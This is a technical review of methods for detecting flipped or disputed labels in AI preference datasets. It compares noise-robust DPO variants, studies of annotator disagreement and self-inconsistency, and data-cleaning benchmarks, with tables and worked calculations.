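With an ordinary language model, the values for flipped and correct labels overlap almost completely. Kong and colleagues therefore first tune the model with DPO on about 50 comparisons whose labels they trust. They then compute $D$ for the whole dataset and fit two bell curves to the results. Reversing a label changes only the sign of $D$, so the curves must be mirror images, with correct labels centered at $-\mu$ and flipped ones at $\mu$. If both have standard deviation $s$ and a share $e$ of the labels is flipped, then

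$$\frac{P(\text{flipped} \mid D)}{P(\text{not flipped} \mid D)} = \frac{e}{1-e}\cdot\exp\!\left(\frac{2\mu D}{s^2}\right)$$

This is the earlier formula for the odds of a flip, with $-2\mu D/s^2$ in place of the margin. Fitting the curves thus estimates the flip rate and calibrates the statistic in one step. PerpCorrect reverses every label for which a flip is more likely than not, which is where the two weighted curves cross. (The published pseudocode reverses the labels on the other side of the crossing point. This contradicts the definition of $D$ and is presumably a slip.)

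For example, if $\mu$ and $s$ are both 1 and 20% of labels are flipped, the curves cross at 0.69, and the method finds 62% of the flips with 77% precision. To separate the curves further, Kong and colleagues repeat the procedure over several rounds. In each round, they add to the trusted data a small share of the labels that look most certainly correct, and they reverse and add those that look most certainly flipped.

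The PerpCorrect paper reports how often the finished models rank the chosen answers higher on a test set, but it gives no precision or recall for real data. In one test, 40% of the labels in Golden HH, a variant of Anthropic's dataset, were flipped uniformly at random. A Llama 2 model tuned with ordinary DPO then reached 53% accuracy, and one tuned on the corrected labels reached 95%. In a further test at the same flip rate, accuracy was 81% with ten trusted comparisons, 95% with 50 and 96% with 200. The whole procedure took about twice as long as ordinary DPO. A gain of 42 points would hardly be possible unless PerpCorrect had found most of the flips, but Golden HH is unusually predictable.

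### Flips on close comparisons

Under Bradley-Terry noise, which concentrates on close comparisons, the precision of the flags depends on what counts as a mislabel. A perfect reward model contradicts every label that goes against the majority, so its flags have a precision of 100% if those labels count as noise, as they do for Gao and colleagues, and zero if they count as sincere minority choices.

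Slips are also hardest to find on close comparisons, where the margin gives almost no evidence of a flip. Luo and colleagues point out that the damage from these flips is hard to repair. Labels on clear comparisons show which answers people prefer, but only the error rate on close ones shows how sharply preferences change with quality. Flips on close comparisons make people look more undecided than they are, which biases the scale of the margins.

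Labels from a weak reward model are a better target. Their errors are also concentrated in close comparisons, but a more accurate judge's margins would contradict many of them. Most of those margins would be small, however, so a cutoff strict enough to avoid flagging sincere minority choices would also miss most of the errors.

### Careless errors on clear comparisons

Flags work best on slips that reverse an obvious preference. Luo and colleagues simulated such slips using answers that are lists of numerical features, with a weighted sum of the features as the true score. They reversed labels only where the true margin, the difference between the two answers' true scores, was above 3.5, then repeated the simulation with minimums of 1.5, 2.5 and 4.5. At a margin of 1.5, at least 82% of people prefer the better answer, and at 4.5 about 99% do.

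Their method, RW-DPO, attaches a weight $w$ between 0 and 1 to each comparison. If the model gives the recorded label probability $p$, then

$$P(\text{recorded label}) = w\,p + (1-w)(1-p)$$

With a weight of 1, training uses the label as given. With 0.5 the label has no effect, and with 0 it is reversed. Training adjusts the weights along with the model, but a penalty on lowering a weight keeps it at exactly 1 unless the margin is more than a set number of robust standard deviations below zero. The method flags every comparison with a weight below 1.

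Luo and colleagues compared it with three other rules. Trimming drops the comparisons with the highest loss and refits the model, much as Liang and colleagues do. A mean-shift fit allows a separate correction to each comparison's margin, penalizes each correction in proportion to its size, and flags every comparison with a nonzero correction. PLC-DPO, another method from 2026, uses the standardized margin to compute how likely a label is to be correct, flipped or a tie, and mixes the corresponding losses. It doesn't explicitly flag comparisons, so Luo and colleagues counted a comparison as flagged when a flip was the most likely of the three.

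The table gives recall, then precision:

| Method | True margin at least 1.5 | At least 2.5 | At least 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RW-DPO | 70%, 83% | 87%, 87% | 98%, 94% |
| Trimming | 73%, 82% | 86%, 89% | 98%, 97% |
| PLC-DPO | 95%, 30% | 98%, 32% | 100%, 37% |
| Mean-shift | 96%, 22% | 98%, 20% | 100%, 18% |
| RW-DPO, counting only full reversals | 27%, 98% | 37%, 99% | 85%, 99% |

PLC-DPO and the mean-shift fit catch nearly every flip, but they also flag many correct labels (14 to 18% for PLC-DPO and 28 to 37% for the mean-shift fit). Reversing every label they flag would therefore do more harm than good. The last row shows settings meant for automatic reversal, which change almost no correct labels but miss most flips unless the preference is overwhelming.

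Trimming, by far the simplest of these rules, does about as well as RW-DPO here, but it does worse when there are few or no flips. In a companion simulation without any flips, trimming raised the relative error of the estimated preferences from 0.16 to 0.72, while RW-DPO raised it only to 0.18.

This test favors the flags in two ways. Each method was tuned on a fifth of the data, where the labels were guaranteed to be clean. The simulated preferences were also clearer than real ones seem to be, since two annotators who followed them would agree about 82% of the time.

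### Flips tied to a feature

Reward margins can fail completely to detect flips that follow a pattern, because the reward model learns the pattern. Suppose the longer answer is better in half of the comparisons, and annotators always choose it there. In the other half, the shorter answer is better, but annotators mistakenly choose the longer one 60% of the time, so 30% of all labels are flipped.

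A reward model that can detect both quality and length will learn from these labels that the longer answer wins 60% of the time when the two conflict. The flipped labels therefore get a margin of 0.41, and the correct labels in the same half get −0.41. A cutoff at zero flags a fifth of the dataset, all of it correctly labeled. If annotators had made the mistake only 40% of the time, the signs would be reversed, and the same cutoff would flag every flip and nothing else. So the cutoff flags the wrong labels when flips are the majority among comparisons of that kind, even if most labels in the whole dataset are correct.

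Luo and colleagues tested a milder version. They made flips more likely the higher a comparison scored on a feature unrelated to the true preference, and reversed labels in either direction. When the features followed symmetrical bell curves, the reversals pulled equally both ways and the results resembled those for uniform flips. When the features were skewed, the flips pulled the model toward the irrelevant feature. The table shows the angle between the learned and the true preference direction, where zero is perfect:

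| Flip rate | DPO | RW-DPO | DPO with clean labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 16° | 14° | 9° |
| 20% | 24° | 22° | 9° |
| 30% | 37° | 36° | 9° |
| 40% | 58° | 59° | 9° |

RW-DPO helps a little at lower flip rates. At a 40% flip rate, every method tested ended 58° or 59° from the true direction, and those that judge individual comparisons did no better than plain DPO. If the features were spread evenly in all directions, an angle of 58° would put about a third of comparisons in the wrong order.

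The methods fail together because they all rely on evidence from the model they are meant to correct. RW-DPO starts from an ordinary DPO fit to the recorded labels. Luo and colleagues describe an extreme case in which the flipped comparisons are exactly those where the true preference and some other rule disagree. The recorded labels then follow the other rule almost perfectly, so DPO learns that rule, the margins agree with the flipped labels, and RW-DPO stays close to its initial fit. Their guarantee that the method finds clear flips therefore assumes that the initial fit already points in roughly the right direction.

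Luo and colleagues describe a more direct method, flipping-aware DPO (2026), which uses logistic regression to predict each label's chance of being flipped from chosen characteristics of the comparison. They say it recovers the true preferences only if that prediction model is correct. With length as one of the characteristics, it could in principle handle the example above. But the developer would have to judge whether annotators choose long answers by mistake or because they like them, since single labels alone can't show which.

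### Better models without better flags

Papers on noise-robust training usually report win rates, and these can rise without any detection of flips. Luo and colleagues measured both for RW-DPO and PLC-DPO on UltraFeedback. They compared each tuned model with one trained by DPO on the original labels, and measured how strongly each method had corrected flipped and correct labels:

| | RW-DPO | PLC-DPO |
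|---|---|---|
| Average win rate with 10 to 30% flips | 54.1% | 54.0% |
| Win rate with no planted flips | 52.8% | 53.8% |
| Correction on a flipped label relative to a correct one | 2.4 to 3.2 times | 1.0 times |

PLC-DPO corrected flipped labels no more than unflipped ones, yet its models won just as often. Luo and colleagues reconstructed its corrections from the finished model, which may have fitted many of the flips, so PLC-DPO may have been more selective during training. Both methods also beat ordinary DPO on data without planted flips, so some of the benefit must come from a general softening of the DPO loss. The models that won more often ranked slightly fewer clean test comparisons correctly, 62 to 63% compared with 65% for DPO on the same flipped data.

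The same caution applies to *ROPO*. Without planted flips, its models beat DPO's by 16 points on summaries, and Liang and colleagues infer that the original dataset contains significant noise. But their method also changes the loss and adds new comparisons. When they tested the parts separately on UltraFeedback with 40% flips, the new loss raised the win rate from 82.7% to 86.3%, and filtering raised it only to 88.1%. Adding new comparisons then lowered it slightly.

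### From uniform flips to natural labels

Uniform flips are an easy case in one respect, because they make every preference look weaker without systematically favoring any kind of answer. In Luo and colleagues' simulations, plain DPO under uniform flips ended 22° from the true direction on average, and every robust method ended between 21 and 22°. The robust methods restored much of the margins' lost size but hardly changed their order. A reward model trained on uniformly flipped labels is therefore still a fair check on those labels, which isn't guaranteed when errors depend on the content of the answers.

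The results also depend on how predictable the original labels are. Kong and colleagues tuned the same small model, phi-2, on two datasets after correcting planted flips. It reached 96 to 98% accuracy on Golden HH but only 68 to 71% on OASST1, a collection of conversations that volunteers wrote and rated. For comparison, the best of Qin and colleagues' reward models agreed with 72% of test labels on the original HH-RLHF. Suppose a developer flagged every label that contradicted a model with one of these accuracies. The precision would be roughly:

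| Flip rate | Golden HH | OASST1 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 86% | 22% |
| 40% | 95% | 59% |

These estimates come from the finished models' accuracy, and PerpCorrect's own threshold would do somewhat better at low flip rates. Still, most natural preference data resemble OASST1 more than Golden HH, so the high accuracies on Golden HH are a poor guide to accuracy on natural data.

Success on uniform flips should carry over best to errors unrelated to the answers, such as misclicks or a fault that swaps two buttons at random. Developers can estimate recall for such errors on their own data by reversing a small random sample of labels, training as usual and counting how many of the reversals they flag. A method that does well on this test could still miss patterned errors, so developers would have to plant those separately, for instance by reversing labels mainly where annotators chose the shorter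 answer.

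## Are flagged comparisons errors or honest disagreements?

A single label can't show whether the annotator made a mistake or sincerely held a minority opinion. Datasets in which several people judged the same comparison can partly answer this. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studied two such datasets, MultiPref and HelpSteer2, using individual judgments that earlier releases had merged.

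### How often annotators disagree, and about what

Four annotators judged each of MultiPref's roughly 10,000 comparisons. They could prefer either response slightly or significantly, or call a tie. In HelpSteer2, which has about 12,000 comparisons, three to five annotators scored each response separately for helpfulness, from 1 to 5. Zhang and colleagues treated the difference between an annotator's two scores as a preference, which was slight if the scores differed by one point and significant if they differed by more.

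A comparison counted as contested if annotators preferred different responses and at least one of them did so significantly. In MultiPref, 39% of comparisons were contested, as were 24% in HelpSteer2. Annotators had significant preferences on both sides in 11% of all MultiPref comparisons and 15% of all HelpSteer2 comparisons. HelpSteer2's original release left out comparisons with high disagreement, so an audit of that version would find fewer contested comparisons than the annotators produced.

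These rates alone don't rule out error as the main cause. If all four MultiPref annotators agreed on every comparison, but each label had a 10% chance of being flipped, their labels would still differ on 34% of comparisons. About six in seven of those would be three-to-one splits, so many even splits would suggest real disagreement.

Zhang and colleagues read 100 contested comparisons from each dataset and grouped the causes of disagreement into ten categories. Three of the researchers then coded 50 new comparisons from each dataset and agreed moderately well (0.59 and 0.58 after correction for chance).

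| Cause | Example | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Underspecified task | "Pretend you are a postgresql server" | 20% | 22% |
| Verbosity | 356 words or 53 on whether a gold or silver necklace is the better gift | 38% | 44% |
| Format | A numbered list or headed sections on two styles of hot pot | 20% | 32% |
| Aesthetic taste | Two bean recipes in the style of "Jabberwocky" | 14% | 22% |
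| Complexity | A more or less technical account of Schrödinger's cat | 10% | 10% |
| Safety | Whether to describe acceptable ways of physically disciplining a pet | 16% | 0% |
| Capabilities | Declining or attempting a garbled sum | 4% | 4% |
| Complying or refusing | Ideas for a video game about overthrowing the US government | 5% | 4% |
| Two kinds of refusal | Two ways of rejecting a prejudiced premise | 20% | 0% |
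| Errors in the responses | A method for finding prime numbers, offered for a different problem | 14% | 24% |

One comparison can have several causes, so each column adds up to about 160%. With samples this small, the larger percentages could easily be off by ten points.

*From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (Xu, T.Y.S.S and Plank, 2025) summarizes the study by Zhang and colleagues as finding that over 30% of comparisons were contested and that pure annotation error explains fewer than 25% of those. The first figure is right for the two datasets combined (about 31%), though not for HelpSteer2 alone. Zhang and colleagues didn't measure the second. They report that factors such as complexity, verbosity or an underspecified prompt influenced over 75% of disagreements. The rest weren't necessarily annotation errors, and some of the 75% may have been.

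The "errors" row in the table counts faults in the responses, such as false claims, which some annotators may have overlooked or considered minor. The taxonomy has no category for annotators' own slips, such as misclicks or misread instructions. These would be hard to spot because the researchers looked for causes in the comparisons themselves. If an annotator meant to choose the short answer about necklaces but clicked on the long one, the disagreement would still look like one about verbosity. The study therefore shows that most disagreements have a plausible sincere explanation, but not how many were sincere.

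Dissenting labels could account for many flags, whatever caused the dissent. Suppose a developer kept one randomly chosen label for each MultiPref comparison, and a reward model always sided with the majority. The label would contradict the model a quarter of the time on a three-to-one split and half the time on an even one. Flags on contested comparisons alone would then cover 10 to 20% of the dataset. For comparison, the outside reward model that Djuhera and colleagues used contradicted 20 to 30% of the labels in four open datasets.

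### Margins on agreed and contested comparisons

If small margins indicated disagreement, a developer could at least set the contested comparisons aside. Zhang and colleagues tested this by training reward models based on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and scoring 500 held-out comparisons from each dataset. They measured the size of the margin, regardless of which response the annotators had chosen. One model learned to predict the HelpSteer2 helpfulness scores directly, and its average margins were:

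| Annotators' judgments | Average margin |
|---|---|
| Agreed on a winner | 1.57 |
| Contested, with significant preferences on both sides | 1.34 |
| All contested | 1.22 |
| Mostly ties | 0.86 |

Comparisons that most annotators considered ties had the smallest margins. Comparisons that strongly divided annotators had margins almost as large as those of comparisons with a clear winner. A small margin is therefore a better sign that annotators saw a tie than that they disagreed.

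Bradley-Terry models did no better at telling contested comparisons from agreed ones. Zhang and colleagues ranked comparisons by margin size, treating those with smaller margins as more likely to be contested. When a strongly contested comparison was paired with one that had an agreed winner, the contested one had the smaller margin 46% of the time on MultiPref and 48% on HelpSteer2, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

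Those models had learned from majority labels, which record a three-to-one vote as if it were unanimous. Training on every individual label should help, because a three-to-one split corresponds to a Bradley-Terry margin of 1.1 and near-unanimity to a much larger one, but the results were 44% and 49%. Margins also shrank on uncontested comparisons. For those in MultiPref, the average probability the model gave to its preferred response fell from 79% to 67%. One likely reason is that contested responses often differ conspicuously, as the two necklace answers do in length. A model that has learned to prefer longer answers in general will produce a large margin there, even if many people prefer the short one.

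This makes a minority opinion look like a flipped label. Suppose a third of people prefer the short necklace answer, but the model favors the long one by 2 points. If an annotator picks the short answer and 10% of labels are flipped, the formula from the second section gives a 45% chance that this label is flipped. If the margin matched the actual two-to-one split, the chance would be 18%.

Asking a language model for a second opinion doesn't settle whether a flagged comparison is an error or an honest disagreement. When Zhang and colleagues used a language model to judge the MultiPref comparisons, it picked a winner in 73% of those with an agreed winner and 74% of the contested ones. On HelpSteer2 the rates were 65% and 57%. Wang and colleagues' check of low-margin labels with GPT-4 therefore can't show whether people would disagree about those comparisons. The judge also tended to favor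 compliance. On contested MultiPref comparisons between complying with a request and refusing it, it chose the complying answer 68% of the time and the refusal 18%.

### Reward models that predict disagreement

A reward model can instead learn to predict how much people will differ. Zhang and colleagues gave each response a mean score $\mu$ and a standard deviation $\sigma$, so that the difference between two responses follows a bell curve:

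$$r_A-r_B \sim \mathcal{N}\!\left(\mu_A-\mu_B,\;\; \sigma_A^2+\sigma_B^2-2\rho\,\sigma_A\sigma_B\right)$$

The correlation $\rho$ accounts for annotators judging similar responses similarly. During training, $\rho$ depends on the share of annotators who called a tie. A reward difference between −0.5 and 0.5 counts as a tie, one from 0.5 to 1.5 as a slight preference, and anything larger as a significant preference. Training adjusts the means and standard deviations until the predicted shares of each verdict match the annotators' votes.

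Suppose response A's mean reward is 0.5 higher than B's. If the standard deviation of the difference is 0.4, nearly everyone should call a tie or slightly prefer A. If the standard deviation is 3, about 37% should significantly prefer A and 25% should significantly prefer B. An ordinary reward model that output only the mean difference would give both comparisons the same margin.

To find contested comparisons, Zhang and colleagues subtracted a multiple of the two standard deviations from the size of the mean difference, with low values marking likely disagreement. Another of their models predicted the full distribution of scores from 1 to 5 and used the probability of extreme scores, which worked better on HelpSteer2. They report that the chance of ranking a contested comparison above an agreed one was 0.16 higher than with standard reward models. Given the rates above, that would put the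 chance between 60 and 65%. Accuracy at predicting the preferred response stayed about the same. These disagreement scores are useful for choosing which comparisons to send to more annotators, but they are far too weak to decide whether an individual flagged comparison is a mistake.

Zhang and colleagues applied a model that predicts disagreement to WildBench, a test based on real users' prompts, and read the 50 prompts with the highest predicted disagreement. Twenty-one raised a question of whether to comply or refuse, and eight were underspecified. Without the same counts for the other prompts, it isn't clear how much more common such cases are among the 50.

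A predicted variance is harder to interpret when the data contain only chosen and rejected labels. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* proves that multiplying every mean and standard deviation by the same number leaves all predicted preferences unchanged, so binary labels can't determine the scale. Zhang and colleagues set a scale by fixing the boundaries between ties, slight preferences and significant ones. A common scale factor wouldn't change how comparisons rank from least to most contested. But the predicted means and standard deviations were also strongly correlated in practice, which suggests that the model hadn't separated quality from disagreement.

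The proposed remedy adds two yes-or-no labels for each response, showing whether its quality exceeds a low threshold $\tau_1$ and a high threshold $\tau_2$. If $z_1$ and $z_2$ are the points on a standard bell curve that correspond to the shares of people answering yes, then

$$\sigma = \frac{\tau_2-\tau_1}{z_1-z_2}, \qquad \mu = \tau_1+\sigma z_1$$

Suppose the thresholds are −1 and 1, and 84% of people think a response clears the lower one while 16% think it clears the higher one. The response's mean is then 0 and its standard deviation is 1. If the shares are instead 60% and 40%, the mean is still 0 but the standard deviation is about 4, because opinions of the response are much more divided.

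In the experiments, however, an external reward model or a language model judge scored each response to produce the threshold labels, so the labels don't directly show how people disagree. Using them did weaken the correlation between mean and standard deviation, and it raised the RewardBench accuracy of a 3-billion-parameter model trained on MultiPref from 72% to between 78 and 82%, though some of that gain may come from the external model's knowledge. On another benchmark, PPE-P, the version that used the cheaper of two language model judges scored 58.2%, slightly below the ordinary reward model's 59.3%. The main experiments tested accuracy, calibration and the quality of tuned models, but not whether the predicted variance separates contested comparisons from agreed ones.

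### Annotators who disagree with themselves

Disagreement between people is evidence of different values only if each person would give roughly the same answer again. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* questions whether people are that consistent, citing decades of survey research in which people answered questions they had no settled opinion on. Its analysis of PRISM includes 44 cases where the same annotator scored the same response to the same prompt at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. In one case, an annotator gave a routine reply to "Hello" scores of 10, 50 and 100.

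The researchers judged that annotators had no real preference in 57% of the 44 cases. In another 32%, they thought annotators had formed their preferences on the spot. For example, a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model, which could seem either balanced or evasive, received scores of 87 and 54. They attributed 9% to confusion or carelessness and the remaining case to a real but unsettled view. These shares are the researchers' interpretations, and they don't show how often annotators contradict themselves, because the researchers selected only cases with large gaps. The much higher inconsistency rate reported earlier for PRISM came from matching items by their prompts, so many of its gaps may be between scores for different answers.

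A second analysis used *PluriHarms* (2026), a dataset in which US-based annotators rated how harmful prompts were. One researcher judged that three pairs of prompts made essentially the same request in different words. About 17% of the paired ratings differed by more than 30 points. One annotator rated a request to override a nuclear reactor's safety controls 100 and a reworded version 0.

Averaging removes only some of this inconsistency. For two versions of a question about reverse-engineering software, 22% of annotators changed their rating by more than 30 points, yet the average ratings differed by only 1 point. For the two reactor prompts, the averages differed by 15 points. The wording shifted these ratings in a common direction, so collecting more ratings of only one version would not have removed this effect.

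*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* claims that filtering out inconsistent annotators changed the majority's harm verdict on 18.6% of prompts. The filter compared how much an annotator's ratings varied within a theme, such as privacy, with how much they varied across random groups of prompts. It didn't test whether people gave the same answer twice. An annotator could therefore count as inconsistent for carefully distinguishing mild from severe privacy violations, even though rating every privacy prompt at 90 would count as perfectly consistent on that theme.

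To measure the effect, the researchers repeatedly drew panels of five annotators and took the majority verdict on each prompt. Compared with drawing from everyone, drawing only from the more consistent half of annotators changed 17 verdicts, and drawing only from the less consistent half changed 11. The 18.6% figure may combine both filters, since 17 is 18.6% of about 91 prompts and the total of 28 is 18.6% of about 150. Because both filters changed some verdicts, part of the effect may come from dropping half the annotators rather than from dropping the inconsistent ones.

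The 13.2-point figure is the difference in average ratings between the more and less consistent halves of the annotators, although the paper's summary presents it as the shift caused by filtering. Keeping only the more consistent half would raise the overall average by about half that. The more consistent annotators rated prompts as more harmful, so removing the others would make the data stricter as well as less variable. All these ratings are of single prompts rather than choices between two answers, so the percentages don't carry over to preference comparisons.

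Inconsistency varied more between themes than between annotators, and annotators' demographic, political and psychological traits hardly predicted it. Screening out a few unreliable people therefore wouldn't solve the problem either.

### Noise to remove, or information about values?

Much work on reward models, including that of Wang and colleagues and of Gao and colleagues, treats disagreement as noise, which is also why developers commonly reduce several votes to a majority label. This is practical because a reward model needs a single target. Some disagreement also comes from oversights, which discussion can correct. A developer learns nothing about anyone's values from a label with no preference behind it, such as a random score for a greeting.

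Xu and colleagues, by contrast, argue that annotators may weigh accuracy, brevity, empathy and tone differently without being wrong. They want datasets to preserve this variation as an end in itself (the German *Selbstzweck* in the paper's title), not just because it may improve a model. To the objection that a system often has to make one decision, they reply that courts issue a binding majority ruling but also publish the dissenting opinions. Similarly, a developer can choose one policy and still keep every annotator's label. Xu and colleagues accept that some labels are plain errors and that separating them from real differences is difficult in practice.

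The disagreement is partly a factual one about how much of the conflict between labels would disappear if annotators had clearer instructions or a second look. How to handle the rest depends on whom the model should serve. Reversing every label with a negative margin treats all of those labels as noise. If 60% of people prefer one answer, reversing the other 40% of labels makes the preference look unanimous, and a reward model trained on the result will exaggerate the majority's preference.

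For a developer with a fixed policy, some flagged comparisons may be neither errors nor honest disagreements. Zhang and colleagues mention the rule that a model should refuse whenever any user thinks it should. If three of four annotators choose the answer that complies and one chooses the refusal, the majority label violates this rule. A reward model that has learned the majority's preference would flag the vote for refusal, which is the only label that follows the rule.

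### What repeated labels and written reasons can settle

Comparing how often people agree with themselves and with each other separates wavering from division. For one comparison, let $q$ be a person's own chance of choosing answer A, which can vary from person to person. If people answer independently each time, then

$$\text{agreement with oneself} - \text{agreement with others} = 2\,\mathrm{Var}(q)$$

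The reward margin can be the same whether people waver or firmly disagree. Suppose 60% of all choices go to A. If each person picks A 60% of the time, people agree with themselves and with others equally often, 52% of the time. If 60% of people always pick A and 40% always pick B, they still agree with others 52% of the time, but they always agree with themselves.

Asking the same annotator again can also help determine whether an individual flagged label is an error. Suppose a comparison has a margin of −2 and a 45% chance of a flipped label, and annotators have firm preferences but accidentally record the wrong choice 10% of the time. If the annotator makes the same choice again, the chance that the first label was flipped drops to 8%. If the annotator switches, it rises to 88%. Another annotator's choice would show more about which response people tend to prefer, but not whether the first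 annotator intended the recorded choice. The calculation doesn't hold for annotators whose preferences waver, because they may switch without having made a mistake either time.

Repeating comparisons need not cost much. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* recommends repeating 5 to 8% of each annotator's items, with at least 20 others in between so that annotators don't just remember their answers. At 50 cents a label, repeating 5% of 10,000 labels adds $250 to a budget of $5,000. The paper suggests at least 15 to 20 repeats per annotator, but that gives only a rough measure of one person's reliability. Someone who agrees with themselves 80% of the time could easily score from 60 to 95% on 20 repeats.

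Consistency doesn't show that an annotator understood the task. Someone who takes "helpful" to mean "informative" will give stable answers, as will someone who takes it to mean "emotionally supportive". Their labels will conflict even if they hold the same values, and the remedy is a clearer question. The form of the question can also change the label. Psychologists have long known that people may choose one option in a direct comparison yet give the other a higher rating, so the same person could give opposite labels under MultiPref's direct comparisons and HelpSteer2's ratings without making a mistake.

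Written reasons can expose such misunderstandings. Xu and colleagues count a label as an error if the annotator chose it for an invalid reason. A margin contains no information about reasons. Suppose an annotator prefers the response that offers a prime-finding method for a different problem. If the annotator's reason is "It explains the right algorithm," they have made a factual mistake, but "I could follow this one" suggests they value clarity, which the developer may or may not want to reward. Reasons are weaker evidence when people form their preferences on the spot, because they may make up the explanation then too.

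## Are flagged comparisons the ones that make the trained model worse?

A developer can test whether flagged comparisons make the trained model worse without knowing which of their labels are wrong. The developer trains one model on the full dataset and another without the flagged comparisons, then has a judge compare the two. The result doesn't have to match the share of flagged comparisons that are mislabeled, because a flipped label on a near tie teaches the model almost nothing false, and a correct label may do harm if the model can't learn what makes the chosen answer better.

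### Thirteen cleaning methods compared

Yeh and Li (2025) ran the broadest comparison of this kind in *Clean First, Align Later*. Their benchmark, PrefCleanBench, covers 13 methods in three families. Each method uses a rule to mark comparisons, then either removes them or flips their labels.

| Family | A comparison is marked if | Treatments |
|---|---|---|
| Language model judge | GPT-4o scores the rejected answer higher | Remove, flip |
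| Reward models | It is in the lowest 10 to 40% by mean margin of eight models trained on the same data | Remove, flip |
| Reward models | All six of a committee of public models score the rejected answer higher | Remove, flip |
| Reward models | More than half of the committee do | Remove, flip |
| Heuristics | Its prompt is not among the 6,000 most complex, judged by the number of topic tags | Remove |
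| Heuristics | Its prompt adds no new tags to those already selected | Remove |
| Heuristics | The prompt doesn't help a language model predict the chosen answer, or makes it very easy to predict | Remove |
| Heuristics | It is in the lowest 10 to 40% by the difference in that predictability score between the two answers | Remove, flip |

For each method, Yeh and Li trained Llama 3 8B to imitate the chosen answers in the cleaned data and then tuned it with DPO. They did this on four datasets: HH-RLHF, UltraFeedback, HelpSteer2 and PKU-SafeRLHF, which concentrates on safety. A reward model that had played no part in the cleaning then scored the tuned models' answers. The table gives the average scores for a selection of methods:

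| Method | HH-RLHF | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No cleaning | 6.00 | 4.11 | 6.32 | 6.51 |
| Majority vote, remove | 7.29 | 4.25 | 8.48 | 6.83 |
| Majority vote, flip | 7.01 | 4.03 | 3.18 | 5.46 |
| Unanimous vote, remove | 6.28 | 4.05 | 3.27 | 5.21 |
| Mean margin, remove | 6.33 | 3.89 | 6.48 | 6.53 |
| Mean margin, flip | 5.25 | 4.11 | 6.13 | 5.21 |
| GPT-4o, remove | 6.11 | 4.19 | 6.93 | 5.66 |
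| Prompt complexity, remove | 6.72 | 4.00 | 7.03 | 6.52 |

Removing the comparisons that a majority of the committee rejected gave the best average score on all four datasets. It also beat leaving the data uncleaned in 30 of 32 combinations of dataset and training objective. With four other base models, it beat leaving the data uncleaned in 11 of 16 cases, and all five failures were on UltraFeedback or HelpSteer2.

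Removal worked better than flipping. Five of the marking rules were tested with both treatments, and removal scored higher in 16 of the 20 direct comparisons across the datasets. Removal beat no cleaning in 13 of the 20 cases, while flipping beat it in only three. Part of the reason may be that, after a flip, the model learns in the first training stage to imitate an answer that the annotator rejected, so a wrong flip does harm there as well as in the preference training that follows.

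To look for another reason, Yeh and Li read 50 HelpSteer2 comparisons that the majority vote had flagged and 50 that it had kept. Many of the flagged ones had poor prompts, such as a bare greeting, a vague question or a request for product descriptions without any product data. The answers to such prompts tend to be generic or made up, so neither is worth training the model to prefer. Some of the flagged comparisons had correct labels, which flipping would have made wrong.

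GPT-4o also compared each cleaned model's answers with the uncleaned model's on 200 test prompts. These scores are harder to interpret because ties count as successes. If a fifth of the verdicts are ties, two equally good models each score 60%. The prompt complexity rule, which uses neither the answers nor the label, scored highest on both HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF. As with the noise-robust methods, a better model doesn't prove that the cleaning found wrong labels.

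The mean margin rule is closest to Wang and colleagues' flags, and its results were mixed. Yeh and Li removed 10, 20, 30 and 40% of each dataset and reported the best cutoff in their main results. In six of the 16 combinations, the average score was higher than that of the model trained on uncleaned data. On UltraFeedback, the average score fell each time they removed a larger share.

Another result is hard to explain by label quality. On PKU-SafeRLHF, removing only the comparisons that all six committee members rejected cut the average score from 6.32 to 3.27, but removing every comparison that a majority rejected, including the unanimous ones, raised it to 8.48. Unstable training could produce differences this large, and ruling it out would require repeated runs rather than single scores.

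The committee may beat GPT-4o because its preferences are closer to those of the reward model that did the final scoring. Yeh and Li instead suggest that when both answers are equally bad, a single judge has to pick one and so keeps about half of such comparisons, while the committee splits and removes more of them. Their voting rule makes this doubtful. Removal takes at least four votes out of six, and if each model in effect tosses a coin, that happens only 34% of the time, which is less often than with a single judge.

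Yeh and Li acknowledge that, without known errors, they can't measure any method's recall or its rate of false alarms.

### Wrong labels or hard ones?

*Principled Data Selection for Alignment* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2025) makes the best-known argument that harmful comparisons need not be mislabeled. (This is a different Gao from the one behind the noise simulations.) The paper argues that some comparisons are too difficult for a given model and that training on them makes it worse.

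They measure difficulty by splitting the dataset in half three different ways, training a DPO model on each half, and averaging each comparison's loss under the models that weren't trained on it. The comparisons they call most difficult are therefore the ones a developer would flag for low held-out implicit margins.

In 40 training runs with four models and varying data, Gao and colleagues recorded the step after which each of 300 test comparisons kept an implicit margin above 0.4. The ranking of the comparisons by this step was similar from run to run, and for each model it had a correlation of about 0.93 with their ranking by held-out loss.

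Their method, Selective DPO, trains only on the easier half of UltraFeedback, from easy to hard. On AlpacaEval 2, where a judge compares the answers with GPT-4 Turbo's, the win rates were:

| Model | DPO | Selective DPO | DPO, length-controlled | Selective DPO, length-controlled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 12.5% | 28.9% | 15.1% | 27.1% |
| Llama 3 8B | 15.5% | 25.3% | 18.2% | 24.9% |

The advertised gain of 9 to 16% is in percentage points of the raw win rate. Correcting for answer length reduces the gains in the table to 7 and 12 points. Most of the benefit came from leaving out the hard half of the comparisons, since shuffling the easy ones made little difference.

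To test whether the hard comparisons were mislabeled, Gao and colleagues flipped the labels of the hardest 40% in a smaller dataset, Argilla-dpo-mix-7k. Performance still dropped when training reached those comparisons. On UltraFeedback, they flipped labels that contradicted a public reward model, ArmoRM, and the raw win rate rose by less than a point. They concluded that label noise was not the main cause of the drop.

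Reversing labels in bulk helps only when most of them are wrong, so the first test doesn't rule out a large minority of errors. That test also used a dataset that Gao and colleagues chose for its high quality. The drop was larger on UltraFeedback, which they say is known to contain mislabeled comparisons. The ArmoRM test addresses the question more directly, but correcting some labels and spoiling others could also leave the win rate almost unchanged.

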